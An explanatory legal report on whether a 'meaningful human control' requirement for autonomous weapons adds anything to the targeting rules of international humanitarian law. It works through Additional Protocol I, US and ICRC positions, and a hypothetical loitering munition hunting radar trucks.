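# Does a Human Control Requirement for Weapons Add Anything to Existing Humanitarian Law?

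## Targeting law, autonomous weapons and the call for human control

International humanitarian law (IHL), which many military lawyers call the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a conflict may fight. It binds both sides, whichever started the war. One part bans or restricts particular weapons, such as chemical and biological ones. Another part, the law of targeting, covers attacks with any lawful weapon. Apart from special rules on landmines, IHL does not explicitly mention autonomous weapons, which, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention.

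Since 2013, campaigners and a growing number of states have called for a new rule requiring humans to keep control over autonomous weapons. The best-known wording is "meaningful human control". This report uses "control requirement" for any such rule, whatever its wording. The United States, Israel and some military lawyers object that the law of targeting already settles how much human involvement an attack needs.

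### The three targeting duties

The main text on targeting is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. Most of its targeting rules apply to "attacks", which Article 49 defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Returning fire from a trench therefore counts as an attack, just as a bombing raid does.

The first duty is distinction. Under Article 48, the parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack unless, and only for as long as, they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing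 or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, but a hotel qualifies only in special circumstances, such as when troops are sleeping in it. Article 51 also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks not directed at a specific military objective and attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires.

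Proportionality applies even when the target is a military objective. Articles 51 and 57 prohibit an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test concerns expectations at the time of the decision, so an attack is not unlawful merely because it turns out badly. The Protocol does not specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify.

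The third duty, set out in Article 57, is to take precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and tactics to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must warn civilians where circumstances permit. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the civilian harm would be excessive, the attack must stop.

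Protocol I had 174 parties as of June 2024, according to a United Nations list, including China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom, but not the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran or Türkiye. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, mainly because it objected to a clause, largely unrelated to targeting, that extends the Protocol to wars of national liberation.

Customary international law binds these states instead. It consists of rules that states follow in practice and accept as law, and it applies without any signature. In 2005 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL worldwide, published a study identifying 161 customary rules. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of October 2025, cites rules from that study for all three targeting duties.

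There is thus agreement that the three duties exist, but less agreement on their exact wording. James Schoettler notes that the US Defense Department's manual on the law of war generally repeats the government's long-standing view of customary law. Cadwalader's *The Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities in Additional Protocol I* (2011) went through official US documents one by one because no single authoritative list shows which provisions of the Protocol the United States accepts. For joint operations, *Basics of Law of Armed Conflict* (2019), a chapter of a US Army and Marine Corps field manual, warns that partner states may have different obligations and may interpret even a shared treaty provision differently. An argument that depends on the exact wording of Article 57 is therefore stronger against the United Kingdom than against the United States.

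### What counts as an autonomous weapon

As the ICRC describes it, a person activates an autonomous weapon, and its sensors then measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or radar signals. The weapon compares these readings with a target profile, which is a general description of a type of target. If they match, the weapon "engages" the target, meaning it applies force to it. The user has chosen a kind of object, an area and a period, but not the particular object the weapon will hit or the exact moment and place.

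A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence. A landmine does, with a footstep or the weight of a vehicle as its target profile. Plenty of sophisticated equipment falls outside the definition, such as a missile that homes in on the one tank a pilot picked out, or a drone that only navigates by itself. Software that recommends targets to a human staff is also outside it, though it raises related worries about how closely people check the recommendations.

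Armed forces have used autonomous weapons for years. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), the paper that opened the debate on human control, cites Phalanx as a defensive example and SMArt 155 as an offensive one. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun on warships that can detect and fire at incoming missiles when the crew would have only seconds to react. SMArt 155 is an artillery shell that releases smaller munitions over an area, where they scan the ground for armoured vehicles and fire at anything that matches. Certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and strike it, are also offensive.

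Militaries currently use autonomous weapons more cautiously than the definition would allow. According to the ICRC, they typically target missiles, radars, warships and similar objects that are military by nature, mostly where there are no civilians. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them and can intervene. Landmines are the main exception. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening, with more offensive systems, a wider range of targets and more AI in targeting.

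The older systems show that control over a weapon can take more than one form. Nobody steers a SMArt 155 munition once the gun has fired, but the gunners know what its sensors respond to and decide where and when those sensors will operate. They can therefore have control over effects, meaning they can anticipate, direct and limit what the weapon does in a particular attack. Much of the later disagreement is about whether this control is enough, and in which surroundings.

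### How "meaningful human control" entered the debate

Article 36 is a small British organisation that works on weapons law and policy. It is named after the article of Additional Protocol I that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. On 23 April 2013 it published *Killer Robots* and hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition. The group's press release that day was *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013).

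The paper was about a contradiction in British policy. A defence minister had told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Yet a 2011 doctrine note from the Ministry of Defence described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area, reports what it finds and waits for a human to authorise the attack. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire on the strength of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and "entirely legal", so long as the controlling system properly assessed the principles of IHL and satisfied the rules of engagement. The ministry added that distinction and proportionality would be particularly hard for a machine, but the scenario it considered lawful involved no human decision on the individual target. In 2011, at least one defence ministry therefore read IHL as permitting attacks without the human control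 that its ministers soon promised always to keep. A doctrine note is one government's opinion, not a source of law, and this one was about a machine that did not exist.

Article 36 asked the government to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and to support a treaty that would make this binding. It set out what such control needs, in a list that it did not present as complete:

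- The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting any specific object as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon in that setting.
- A human must start the attack by a positive action.
- Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

The group thought that setting a mission's parameters in advance would clearly not be enough, because some human always does that. The word "individual" was also important. The group accepted that one attack may involve several target objects, but argued that control stops being meaningful when a weapon goes on to make several attacks that each require a fresh and timely assessment of the target, the context and the likely effects.

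Article 36 wrote that a strong case could be made that fully autonomous weapons were incompatible with IHL, but that existing rules did not explicitly prohibit them or explicitly require meaningful human control over every attack. The Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt had already told Parliament in March 2013 that existing IHL was sufficient to regulate these weapons and that Britain had no plans to call for a ban.

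The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on quickly, partly because it was vague. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper, Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes traced it to two premises. One is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The other is that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's prompt, without understanding the situation, is not exercising substantive control. These premises leave a great deal open, as Roff and Moyes acknowledged. They wrote that "meaningful" served mainly to signal that states still had to define the concept together. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) accepted that "sufficient", "adequate" or "necessary" could replace "meaningful".

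Sympathetic lawyers saw this weakness. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), credited Article 36 with putting the phrase at the centre of the debate but called the requirement, as it stood, "little more than an empty box". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, observed that people were also repeating the phrase without its original words "over individual attacks". It could then mean control over a weapon system, over its functions of selecting and striking targets, or over each attack. These are different demands, because a navy that can switch a weapon system off has firm control over it in one sense but may still know very little about what it will hit next.

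### A worked example: the radar trucks

In a hypothetical case, a commander wants to destroy the enemy's truck-mounted air-defence radars. She launches a loitering munition that searches a 5-by-5-kilometre square for two hours and strikes whatever matches the profile of a radar truck. It carries several small warheads, so it can keep searching after a strike. In tests, it mistook one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a radar truck.

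If *n* civilian lorries come into view and the chance of a mistake is *p* for each, the expected number of wrong strikes is *n* × *p*. In open desert, with 40 lorries in view over the two hours, the expected number is 40 × 0.001 = 0.04. Around a busy town, with 2,000 lorries, it is 2. If the mistakes are independent, the same munition, with the same software and error rate, has about a 4 per cent chance of making at least one wrong strike in the desert and about an 86 per cent chance near the town.

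The legal answer may well differ. An air-defence radar is a military objective by nature, so the difficulty lies with the lorries. In the ICRC's view, activating an autonomous weapon against military vehicles of a certain type is an indiscriminate attack when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. The mission near the town seems to fail that test however valuable the radars are. Another lawyer might treat the two lorries as expected incidental harm and apply the proportionality rule, under which a valuable enough radar could justify the mission. The ICRC's test gives no clear result for the desert mission, since it is hard to say whether a 4 per cent chance amounts to a reasonable expectation. Twenty-five such missions would produce one wrong strike on average, though the law judges each attack separately.

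Precautions complicate the case further, because the commander can reduce the expected number of wrong strikes without changing the software. If the lorries are spread evenly, limiting the search to a square of 2.5 by 2.5 kilometres would leave a quarter of them inside it and cut the expected number of wrong strikes near the town from 2 to 0.5. A shorter search would also help, as fewer lorries would pass through. Article 36 suggested in 2017 that a weapon with a broad target profile might need tighter limits on area and time than one with a narrow profile. These estimates hold only if the error rate is the same outside the test range, and decoys, bad weather or an unfamiliar model of lorry could easily change it.

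What the commander has approved depends on what counts as an attack. If the whole two-hour search is one attack, her decision at launch covers everything the munition does, but if each strike is a separate attack, she has launched several without knowing where or against what. The ICRC takes the second view, though it acknowledges that others disagree. It holds that each attack begins when the weapon is activated, so she must judge all possible strikes in advance. The group Article 36 calls for human control over individual attacks, a formula that depends heavily on how "attack" is defined. It warned in 2017 that growing autonomy would encourage ever wider readings of the word.

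How a control requirement would treat the two missions depends on its terms. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a human to choose each target by default, allow exceptions only by international agreement, and treat loitering as a reason for more human control. Under their rule, the munition would probably be unlawful even in the desert. A rule that required only suitable limits on area, time and type of target might allow the desert mission and forbid the one near the town. Many lawyers would reach the same result by applying the three duties alone. Even so, such a rule might give weapons designers and commanders definite requirements on points that the general duties leave open to argument.

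Does IHL permit any use of force that a human control requirement would forbid? If not, could the requirement still be useful?

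## The claim that a control requirement is redundant or circular

Several delegations to the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the "expert group") wanted it to write a new rule on human control. The United States objected in papers for the group, arguing that existing law already covers the subject and that talk of control directs attention to the wrong thing. The group has met since 2017 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and works by consensus, so any government can block a text.

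### The American reading of the law

In *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), the United States began from the premise that targeting duties bind states and other parties to a conflict, not weapons, and that individual people must ensure their side complies. No rule has ever required a homing missile to determine whether its target is a military objective, or to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. The people who use the missile must make those judgments. If they expect excessive civilian harm, they must not fire, even if the weapon selects its own targets.

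This reading answers the common criticism that autonomous weapons must be unlawful because a machine cannot judge proportionality. The machine does not have to judge anything, as long as a person has good reason to expect a lawful result.

The United States applied the same reading to three uses of autonomy in *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019). In the first, an operator spots an enemy anti-aircraft system and fires a missile that guides itself to the system by recognising its radar emissions. The legal analysis is almost the same as for a missile without the extra sensors. In the second, software assesses a possible target for a person who decides whether to strike. In the third, a commander activates a weapon that selects targets she did not know of at the time, much as an army lays anti-tank mines across a mountain pass without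 knowing which tanks will come.

The commander hunting radar trucks is in the same position as the army with the mines. Under the conditions the United States listed for such cases, she must intend to attack only military objectives, and the weapon must be reliable enough to carry out that intention. She must also judge that the risk to civilians is not excessive and take feasible precautions, such as giving warnings, monitoring the weapon or using one that disables itself. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) added factors she should take into account, including the presence of civilians in the area while the weapon operates, the number of real targets there and the weapon's performance in selecting them.

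The redundancy objection is most persuasive when applied to control over effects. To control a weapon's effects, a commander needs much the same facts that she needs to attack lawfully. If she has those facts and limits the weapon's use accordingly, she meets most of what a moderate control requirement would demand, and existing law already requires her to do this.

Yet the United States did not conclude that IHL contains a control requirement under another name. *An exploration of the potential challenges posed by emerging technologies* (2020), its statement to the expert group that September, says that "IHL does not establish a requirement for 'human control' as such". Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, gave the reason in his *Keynote Address to Israel Defense Forces' Third International Conference* (2019). He said that human control can be a useful means of implementing the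 three duties but should not be "an end in itself". He also argued that autonomy can increase people's control over the use of force rather than reduce it, since an automatic gun can hit incoming rockets that no human gunner could hit by hand.

### Human judgment as Pentagon policy

The Pentagon has its own rule on human involvement, Directive 3000.09, an internal policy issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers of autonomous weapons to ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The 2012 version also required senior officials to approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon twice, before development and before fielding. It exempted some weapons, such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attack, but a munition that hunts for radar trucks would have needed approval.

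The United States explained this wording in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018). "Appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment differs between weapons, settings and even functions of a single weapon. "Judgment" differs from control, since an operator may control every function of a weapon and still approve strikes by reflex, with almost no judgment. A machine can also serve human intentions by taking control away from a person. For example, a US Air Force system takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and returns it to the pilot once the danger has passed.

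"Appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful", so anyone who finds "meaningful" empty should doubt "appropriate" too. A partial answer is that a single ministry can give content to a vague standard through its own reviews, training and orders, while the parties to a treaty may each do so differently. Another US reason for keeping such standards national was that fast-moving technology could make an international standard obsolete soon after states agreed on it. That is a better argument against detailed technical rules than against a general principle.

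### The military lawyers' case

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, then teaching at the US Naval War College, wrote *Out of the Loop* (2013) in reply to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban on autonomous weapons. The paper separates the lawfulness of a weapon from the lawfulness of its use. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1990–91 Gulf War were too inaccurate to hit military targets inside cities reliably, so firing them at cities was unlawful, but firing them at troops in open desert could have been lawful. Schmitt and Thurnher argued that an army may likewise use an autonomous weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians where there are no civilians. They added that the law may not hold machines to a higher standard than people, because it requires attackers to act reasonably, not perfectly.

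Their reading of the duty to take precautions is the most relevant to redundancy. On that reading, IHL already forbids an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would do less harm to civilians without lowering the chance of success or putting its operator at significant risk. Near the town, for example, the radar-hunting munition might make 0.5 wrong strikes on average within its reduced search area, and a remotely piloted drone 0.1. If the drone is available and just as likely to succeed, the commander must use it, and a control requirement would change nothing. If the enemy is likely to jam the drone's radio link, she may use the munition instead, provided the attack satisfies distinction and proportionality. A control requirement could make a difference in that case, but the commander would have to give up a mission that IHL would have allowed.

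This protection has a gap because the comparison covers only weapons that are, in Schmitt and Thurnher's phrase, "readily available". An army that has bought only autonomous munitions has no alternative to compare them with when it plans an attack.

Schmitt and Thurnher also held that humans are never really "out of the loop". People still make the judgments the law requires, but they do so earlier, when they program the weapon's limits and when they decide to send it into a particular place. Using the weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer it has been since a person last adjusted it, because the surroundings may have changed. Schmitt and Thurnher expected humans to go on choosing where and when to attack unless artificial intelligence improved dramatically. This was a prediction about how armed forces would behave, and it does not show that the law requires humans to make those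 choices.

Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, went further in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020). He wrote that focusing on the amount of human control "erroneously disregards" the question that matters, whether the weapon can select and attack targets lawfully. He read Article 57 as requiring an analysis but not requiring a human to carry it out. He argued that the legal standard should be the best possible application of the rules, even if no human could match it. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, likewise challenged criticism that depends on the weapons not being human.

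In a companion article, *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)* (2020), Jensen surveyed states' views and found no consensus on the role of human decisions. He concluded that the law does not currently require a human to select and engage targets. The lack of consensus is good evidence that no new customary rule has formed. It is weaker evidence about the meaning of Article 57, which the ICRC reads as calling for human judgments in context.

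Jensen's conclusion and the American statement of 2020 are also hard to reconcile with the charge of redundancy. If IHL does not require human control, a rule requiring it would seem to be new. The objection is stronger as a dilemma: a control requirement that matches IHL is unnecessary, and one that goes further forbids lawful attacks, some of which might have spared civilians. Only the first half concerns redundancy. The second is a claim about good policy that depends on how well people and machines perform.

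### A test for redundancy and circularity

Let *L* be the set of weapon uses that existing IHL allows, and *C* the set of weapon uses that satisfy a proposed control requirement. If both IHL and the requirement apply, an armed force may use weapons only in ways that belong to both sets, *L* ∩ *C*.

- The requirement is redundant if all of *L* lies inside *C*. Then *L* ∩ *C* is simply *L*, and the requirement forbids nothing new.
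- It is additional if at least one use in *L* lies outside *C*.
- It is circular if its authors define *C* as *L*. Nobody can then tell whether a use is controlled without first deciding whether it is lawful.

Every circular requirement is redundant, but a requirement can be redundant without being circular. If every lawful launch already had an officer's signature, a rule requiring signatures would be redundant because it would forbid nothing new. It would not be circular, because anyone could check for a signature without knowing any IHL. An act can also satisfy a control requirement and still be unlawful. A soldier who shoots a prisoner has full control of his rifle, but IHL still forbids the shooting, so the example does not show a defect in the requirement.

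Lawyers disagree about the extent of *L*. The more human judgment a lawyer thinks existing IHL requires, the smaller *L* becomes and the less a control requirement can add. The ICRC thinks IHL requires more human judgment than Jensen does, so its reading gives more support to the claim that a control requirement is redundant.

The test covers only the use of weapons. A requirement that forbids no lawful attack could still do something new, such as guide designers years before anyone plans an attack. The law of targeting gives them little direct guidance. In a 2017 paper, the United States explained that when it reviews the legality of a new weapon, it generally considers whether the weapon would be unlawful in all circumstances, because most targeting questions depend on the facts of a particular operation. A munition that is lawful only in empty desert can pass such a review. Yet the United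 States also noted in the paper that autonomous weapons seem unique in how far they let designers consider targeting issues during development. It acknowledged that the law of war does not require rigorous testing "as such", although testing is useful.

A rule might require designers to build in a time limit, or a display showing what the sensors have detected. Article 36 suggested in 2017 that states could strengthen their weapon reviews as one way of putting a control requirement into practice. Directive 3000.09 already places similar requirements on American designers, including a clear interface and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The two sides therefore agree on much of the substance but disagree about whether it should bind every state.

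### Four variations on the radar trucks

The desert mission is a good starting point because it probably meets the American conditions. It is limited in area and time, and its expected number of wrong strikes is 0.04.

#### A munition without recall

Suppose the commander sets these limits herself but cannot call the munition back. Halfway through the search, an unexpected convoy of 500 civilian lorries drives into the area. The expected number of wrong strikes rises to 0.54, and the chance of at least one rises from about 4 to about 42 per cent. If she could not reasonably have foreseen the convoy, her decision to launch was still lawful, because the law judges it on the information she had.

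On the American reading, the inability to recall the weapon does not make it unlawful either. The United States said that monitoring a weapon and stopping it "might be feasible", depending on the circumstances. Older weapons support this view. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that nobody has ever been able to abort an attack after throwing a rock. But this munition searches for two hours, while a rock is in the air for seconds.

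Jensen is stricter on this point than the US government, whose position he defends. He accepts that nobody can stop a missile or shell once it is on its way, but writes that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack in response to evidence from outside or from their own sensors. A munition that breaks off when it detects heavy traffic might satisfy him, but one that cannot respond to either kind of evidence would not. A rule requiring some means of stopping the attack would therefore add to existing law as the United States reads it, but would be redundant on Jensen's reading. A rule requiring only that humans limit the area, time and type of target would allow the mission.

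#### Limits chosen by software

Suppose a planning program chooses the search area and the launch time, and its choices lead to the same number of wrong strikes as a human officer's. If an officer studies the plan and adopts it, the program is an aid to her decision. The United States would ask how accurate the program is, whether she gives its advice appropriate weight alongside other information, and how urgent the decision is.

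The case is harder when nobody looks at the plan and the only human decision was to switch the program on at the start of the campaign. Jensen's reading of Article 57 seems to allow this, since the program completes the required analysis as well as a person would. The American position is less clear, because it makes people responsible for compliance, but a person who switched on the program weeks earlier had few facts about this attack to judge. Schmitt and Thurnher's assurance that humans decide where and when to attack does not apply here, and their point about elapsed time counts against the mission.

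A rule that a human must set the area and duration of each mission would forbid this one. The rule adds to existing law if Jensen is right about what that law says, but not if IHL already requires a human judgment about each attack. Because the program is as accurate as the officer, the rule would not make civilians any safer in this case. Its supporters would need another reason for it, such as responsibility or human dignity.

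#### Approval within seconds

In another version, the munition reports each radar truck it finds to an operator, who sees no image and has five seconds to approve the strike. She approves everything, so the expected number of wrong strikes stays at 0.04. Roff and Moyes would not count this as substantive control. The United States agrees that such an operator exercises "little, if any, judgment", though it would say she has control.

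That does not make the strikes unlawful. Under the American criteria of 2019, a person may rely on a machine's assessment if the machine rarely mistakes civilian objects for military ones, other information supports the assessment and the situation is urgent. But the share of reports that are false depends on the surroundings as well as the error rate. Suppose the area contains two real radar trucks and the munition finds both. In the desert, it will send an average of 2.04 reports, of which 0.04, or about 2 per cent, are false. Near the town, with 2,000 lorries in view, it will send an average of four, of which two are false, even though the software is equally accurate in both places.

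It therefore seems reasonable to rely on the reports in the desert but not near the town. Even in the desert, the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target may require more than five seconds, since a munition that can circle for two hours can usually wait longer. If neither more time nor a better picture is feasible, the desert strikes are probably lawful, and a rule requiring informed approval of each one would add to existing law. A rule based on limits of area, time and target would allow those strikes, because the commander's limits provide the control and the operator's approval contributes nothing. The least useful rule would require approval without specifying what information the operator needs, so her five-second approvals would satisfy it in both places.

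#### Fighters as targets

Finally, suppose the target profile describes people carrying rifles. A radar truck is military by nature, but a person can lose or gain protection within moments, by surrendering, being wounded or joining the fighting. Schmitt and Thurnher's empty desert does not solve this problem, because there may be wounded or surrendering fighters there even if there are no civilians, and IHL forbids attacks on such fighters too.

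Schmitt and Thurnher thought that software might one day measure doubt by assigning values to evidence, such as a person's size or the fact that he is firing a weapon, and hold fire when the doubt is too great. Until a munition can also recognise surrender and injury, IHL itself rules out most missions against people, so a control requirement would add little. Some uses may remain lawful, such as a brief strike on fighters who are shooting from an isolated position and show no sign of giving up. A control requirement would restrict these uses only if it reserved the choice of each human target to a person or excluded people as targets. The Pentagon's 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 did not extend its exemption for defensive weapons to those that select people as targets, so these needed senior approval.

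### Which definitions avoid circularity?

The simplest definition of meaningful control is control sufficient to comply with IHL. One of the expert group's guiding principles comes close to this, providing that human-machine interaction should ensure that the use of a weapon complies with international law. States can easily accept such a formula because it commits them to nothing new. As a definition, it is circular because it makes *C* the same set as *L*. A designer who asks how much information an operator needs will learn only that the operator needs enough to attack lawfully.

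Other definitions list the elements of control. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, compared several of them in 2016. The list from Article 36 had four items: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgment, with a potential for timely intervention; and accountability to a certain standard. Most of this is not circular, because an engineer can measure how long an operator has to react, and test whether a stop command works, without taking a view on the law.

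The drawback of a control requirement is that someone must decide how much predictability and timeliness is enough, and a threshold high enough to matter will exclude some lawful attacks. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns on these weapons, set very high thresholds. It required full awareness of the target area, time for deliberation and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, objected that many weapons already in use would fail this test. The test would also deprive defensive systems of the speed that makes them effective.

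Horowitz and Scharre's definition is more modest and only partly independent of IHL. They require operators to make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. They also require operators to have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, which is circular again, and design, testing and training to ensure "effective control", which is the term being defined. The requirement of a conscious decision does not depend on IHL. It would exclude the mission that software planned and launched without anyone looking, however accurate the software. Otherwise the definition stays close to *L*, so it would forbid few lawful attacks.

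Crootof did not define "meaningful human control". She defended its vagueness as an aid to agreement, since states often accept a broad principle first and work out its meaning later. Existing law is also vague in places. Its ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature settles extreme cases but leaves others open to dispute. Campaigners thought the ban already covered all anti-personnel landmines, while the United States argued that mines which deactivate themselves were not unlawful as such. Vagueness is a different fault from circularity. Someone who has never read Additional Protocol I can see that a well-informed person who approves each action has meaningful control, and that an untrained person who presses a button whenever a red light comes on does not.

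She proposes that IHL serve as a floor for interpreting the phrase, so that human control may add to distinction, proportionality and precautions but may not weaken them. She would have states reject any definition that puts control first even when this means greater risk to soldiers and civilians. The proposal avoids circularity because the floor excludes some meanings of control without making *C* equal to *L*. But it leaves the content of the requirement to later practice and limits how much the requirement can add.

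Crootof's floor and Schmitt and Thurnher's reading of precautions together limit what a new rule could add. On Schmitt and Thurnher's reading, IHL already requires human control if it would spare civilians without any military disadvantage. If human control would put soldiers and civilians at greater risk, Crootof would reject it. A new rule could then add something where human and machine are equally safe, as with the planning program, or where human control protects civilians but reduces something other than safety, such as speed or the chance of success. The commander whose drone faces jamming may be in the second situation. A control requirement could oblige her to give up the strike, and Crootof's floor would allow that requirement unless giving up the strike put her own forces or civilians in greater danger.

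## What the treaty rules say about human decisions

The wording of Additional Protocol I is the first guide to how much human judgment IHL already requires. A court would start from the ordinary meaning of that wording, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and then use the drafting records to confirm the meaning or resolve an ambiguity. Five provisions bear on autonomous weapons. For each, a court would have to decide whether a human must make the judgment, when it must be made, and whether anyone must be able to act on it after launch.

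Customary law, which binds states outside the Protocol, has less settled wording, as a speaker noted in a personal capacity at a Sanremo round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, IIHL (2021). For example, the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law assigns the duty to verify targets to "each party to the conflict", whereas the Protocol assigns it to particular people.

### Planning and deciding an attack

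Article 57(2)(a) describes those people and their duties using verbs for things that people do. They are "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and among other things they must "refrain from deciding to launch" a disproportionate one.

Delegates at the conference that drafted the Protocol argued about which ranks these words should cover. The Swiss delegation complained that the phrase might burden junior soldiers with a responsibility that belonged to their superiors, and announced that Switzerland would apply the duties only to high commands. Jensen finds similar worries among the Afghan, Austrian, Dutch and Swedish delegations in the conference records. He also quotes the 1987 commentary on the Protocol, according to which a very large majority wanted one provision for every situation, including close combat, where a low-ranking officer may have to decide. The delegates assumed that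 humans would make these decisions, which is weaker than making it a legal requirement.

A person can owe a duty without personally carrying out every step. Quéguiner, an ICRC legal adviser writing in his own name, pointed out in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (2006) that planners nearly always rely on indirect information from intelligence and reconnaissance services. Nobody expects them to know the target at first hand. They are responsible for a wrong decision if they acted incompetently, negligently or in bad faith, and the intelligence services are responsible for unreliable information.

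Jensen extends this with an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof. A fighter pilot attacks a target he cannot see well because of bad weather. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer has reviewed the target, the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the weapon, and the weapon guides itself. The pilot gathers no intelligence and does no legal analysis. Jensen infers that responsibility under Article 57 extends well beyond the person who pulls the trigger, to commanders at every level and to those who develop and approve the weapon. That seems right, but the example gives his argument about autonomous weapons less support than it needs, because someone in the targeting cell examined the pilot's particular target, while nobody examines a particular radar truck before the loitering munition strikes it.

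The commander can still verify much before launch. A radar truck is military by nature, so its legal status will probably be the same an hour later. One exception is a truck that her own troops capture during the search, which still matches the target profile. She cannot verify the civilian lorries one by one, so she must rely on the munition's error rate and what she knows about the traffic. Quéguiner describes verification as a duty to be diligent that does not guarantee a result. An attacker must use the most effective means reasonably available, seek more information in case of doubt, and never bomb on mere suspicion. By that standard, a launch over the desert after a recent traffic count looks diligent, but a launch near the town without a recent count does not.

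The timing of verification is less clear. Verification belongs to the planning stage, but Quéguiner adds that planners must update their information if time passes before the attack. If each strike is a separate attack that begins when the sensors find a match, up to two hours may pass between the commander's check and the attack. On the ICRC's view that every attack begins at activation, there is no such gap. The difference matters little in practice, because the ICRC also expects users to keep collecting and analysing information during the attack, as far as feasible.

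When a target appears suddenly and leaves no time for the usual procedure, armed forces already run a faster analysis based on criteria they set in advance. Quéguiner accepts this if it leaves room for practical precautions, but he cites discouraging reports from the 2003 war in Iraq. Estimates of civilian harm usually worked rather well for planned targets, but staff had too little time to make precise estimates for sudden ones, and disproportionate bombing often followed. An autonomous munition relies even more heavily on preset criteria, since no staff officer looks at the target when it appears.

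Proportionality also requires a forecast. In an ICRC example close to the radar trucks, a force launches loitering weapons against radars as part of an attack on an entire air-defence system. It may value each strike by its contribution to the whole attack, provided that attack is a finite event with defined limits. This helps the commander justify the mission but makes her forecast harder. If the enemy's air defence collapses after two trucks are destroyed, destroying a third brings little advantage, while the danger to anyone near it is unchanged. The munition will strike it anyway, so she must allow for that possibility before launch.

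### Calling off an attack

Article 57(2)(b) provides that an unlawful attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" once the problem "becomes apparent". The drafters did not specify who must cancel the attack, or to whom the problem must become apparent. The ICRC reads the duty as falling on the weapon's user, and infers that instructions issued before an attack are never sufficient precautions on their own.

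Jensen thinks that a person planning an attack must keep applying the law until launch, which makes sense for a shell. For a munition that searches for two hours, the duty seems to last longer, however one counts the attacks. If the search is one attack, it is still under way after launch and somebody could in principle suspend it. If each strike is a separate attack, the later ones have not begun and somebody could cancel them. A lawyer would have to treat the search like a shell's flight to argue that the duty ends at launch.

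However, a duty to cancel an attack is not a duty to use a weapon that can be called back. Article 57(2)(b) clearly requires care, meaning diligent action on the information available, from anyone who learns that an attack has gone wrong. Care is different from capacity, which is the ability to make the weapon follow one's judgment. Read alone, the provision might even favour a commander with no view of the battlefield, because it would never become apparent to her that an attack had gone wrong.

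The duty to take feasible precautions in choosing weapons closes part of this gap. In the ICRC's view, using an autonomous weapon does not excuse failing to take a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. Users may therefore have to choose a munition they can deactivate quickly over one they cannot. The United States is more guarded, writing in 2017 that the advantages of "smart" weapons should not be construed as necessarily requiring states to use them whenever they are available. Several weapons treaties define "feasible" as what is practicable or practically possible, taking into account both military and humanitarian considerations. A shortage of recallable munitions or a jammed radio link could therefore justify using a munition that cannot be recalled.

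The ICRC goes further and concludes that designers need to build autonomous weapons so that users can monitor them and intervene in time. Such designs would make the duty to cancel an attack far more effective. But the ICRC infers this requirement from the purpose of the rule, as Article 57 contains nothing about design.

### Constant care

Article 57(1) requires that "constant care shall be taken" to spare civilians in the conduct of military operations. Many lawyers read it as a preamble to the more concrete duties that follow. Quéguiner argues instead that it can create obligations of its own because its scope is wider. The later duties concern attacks, while "military operations" also include troop movements, manoeuvres and other activities before combat.

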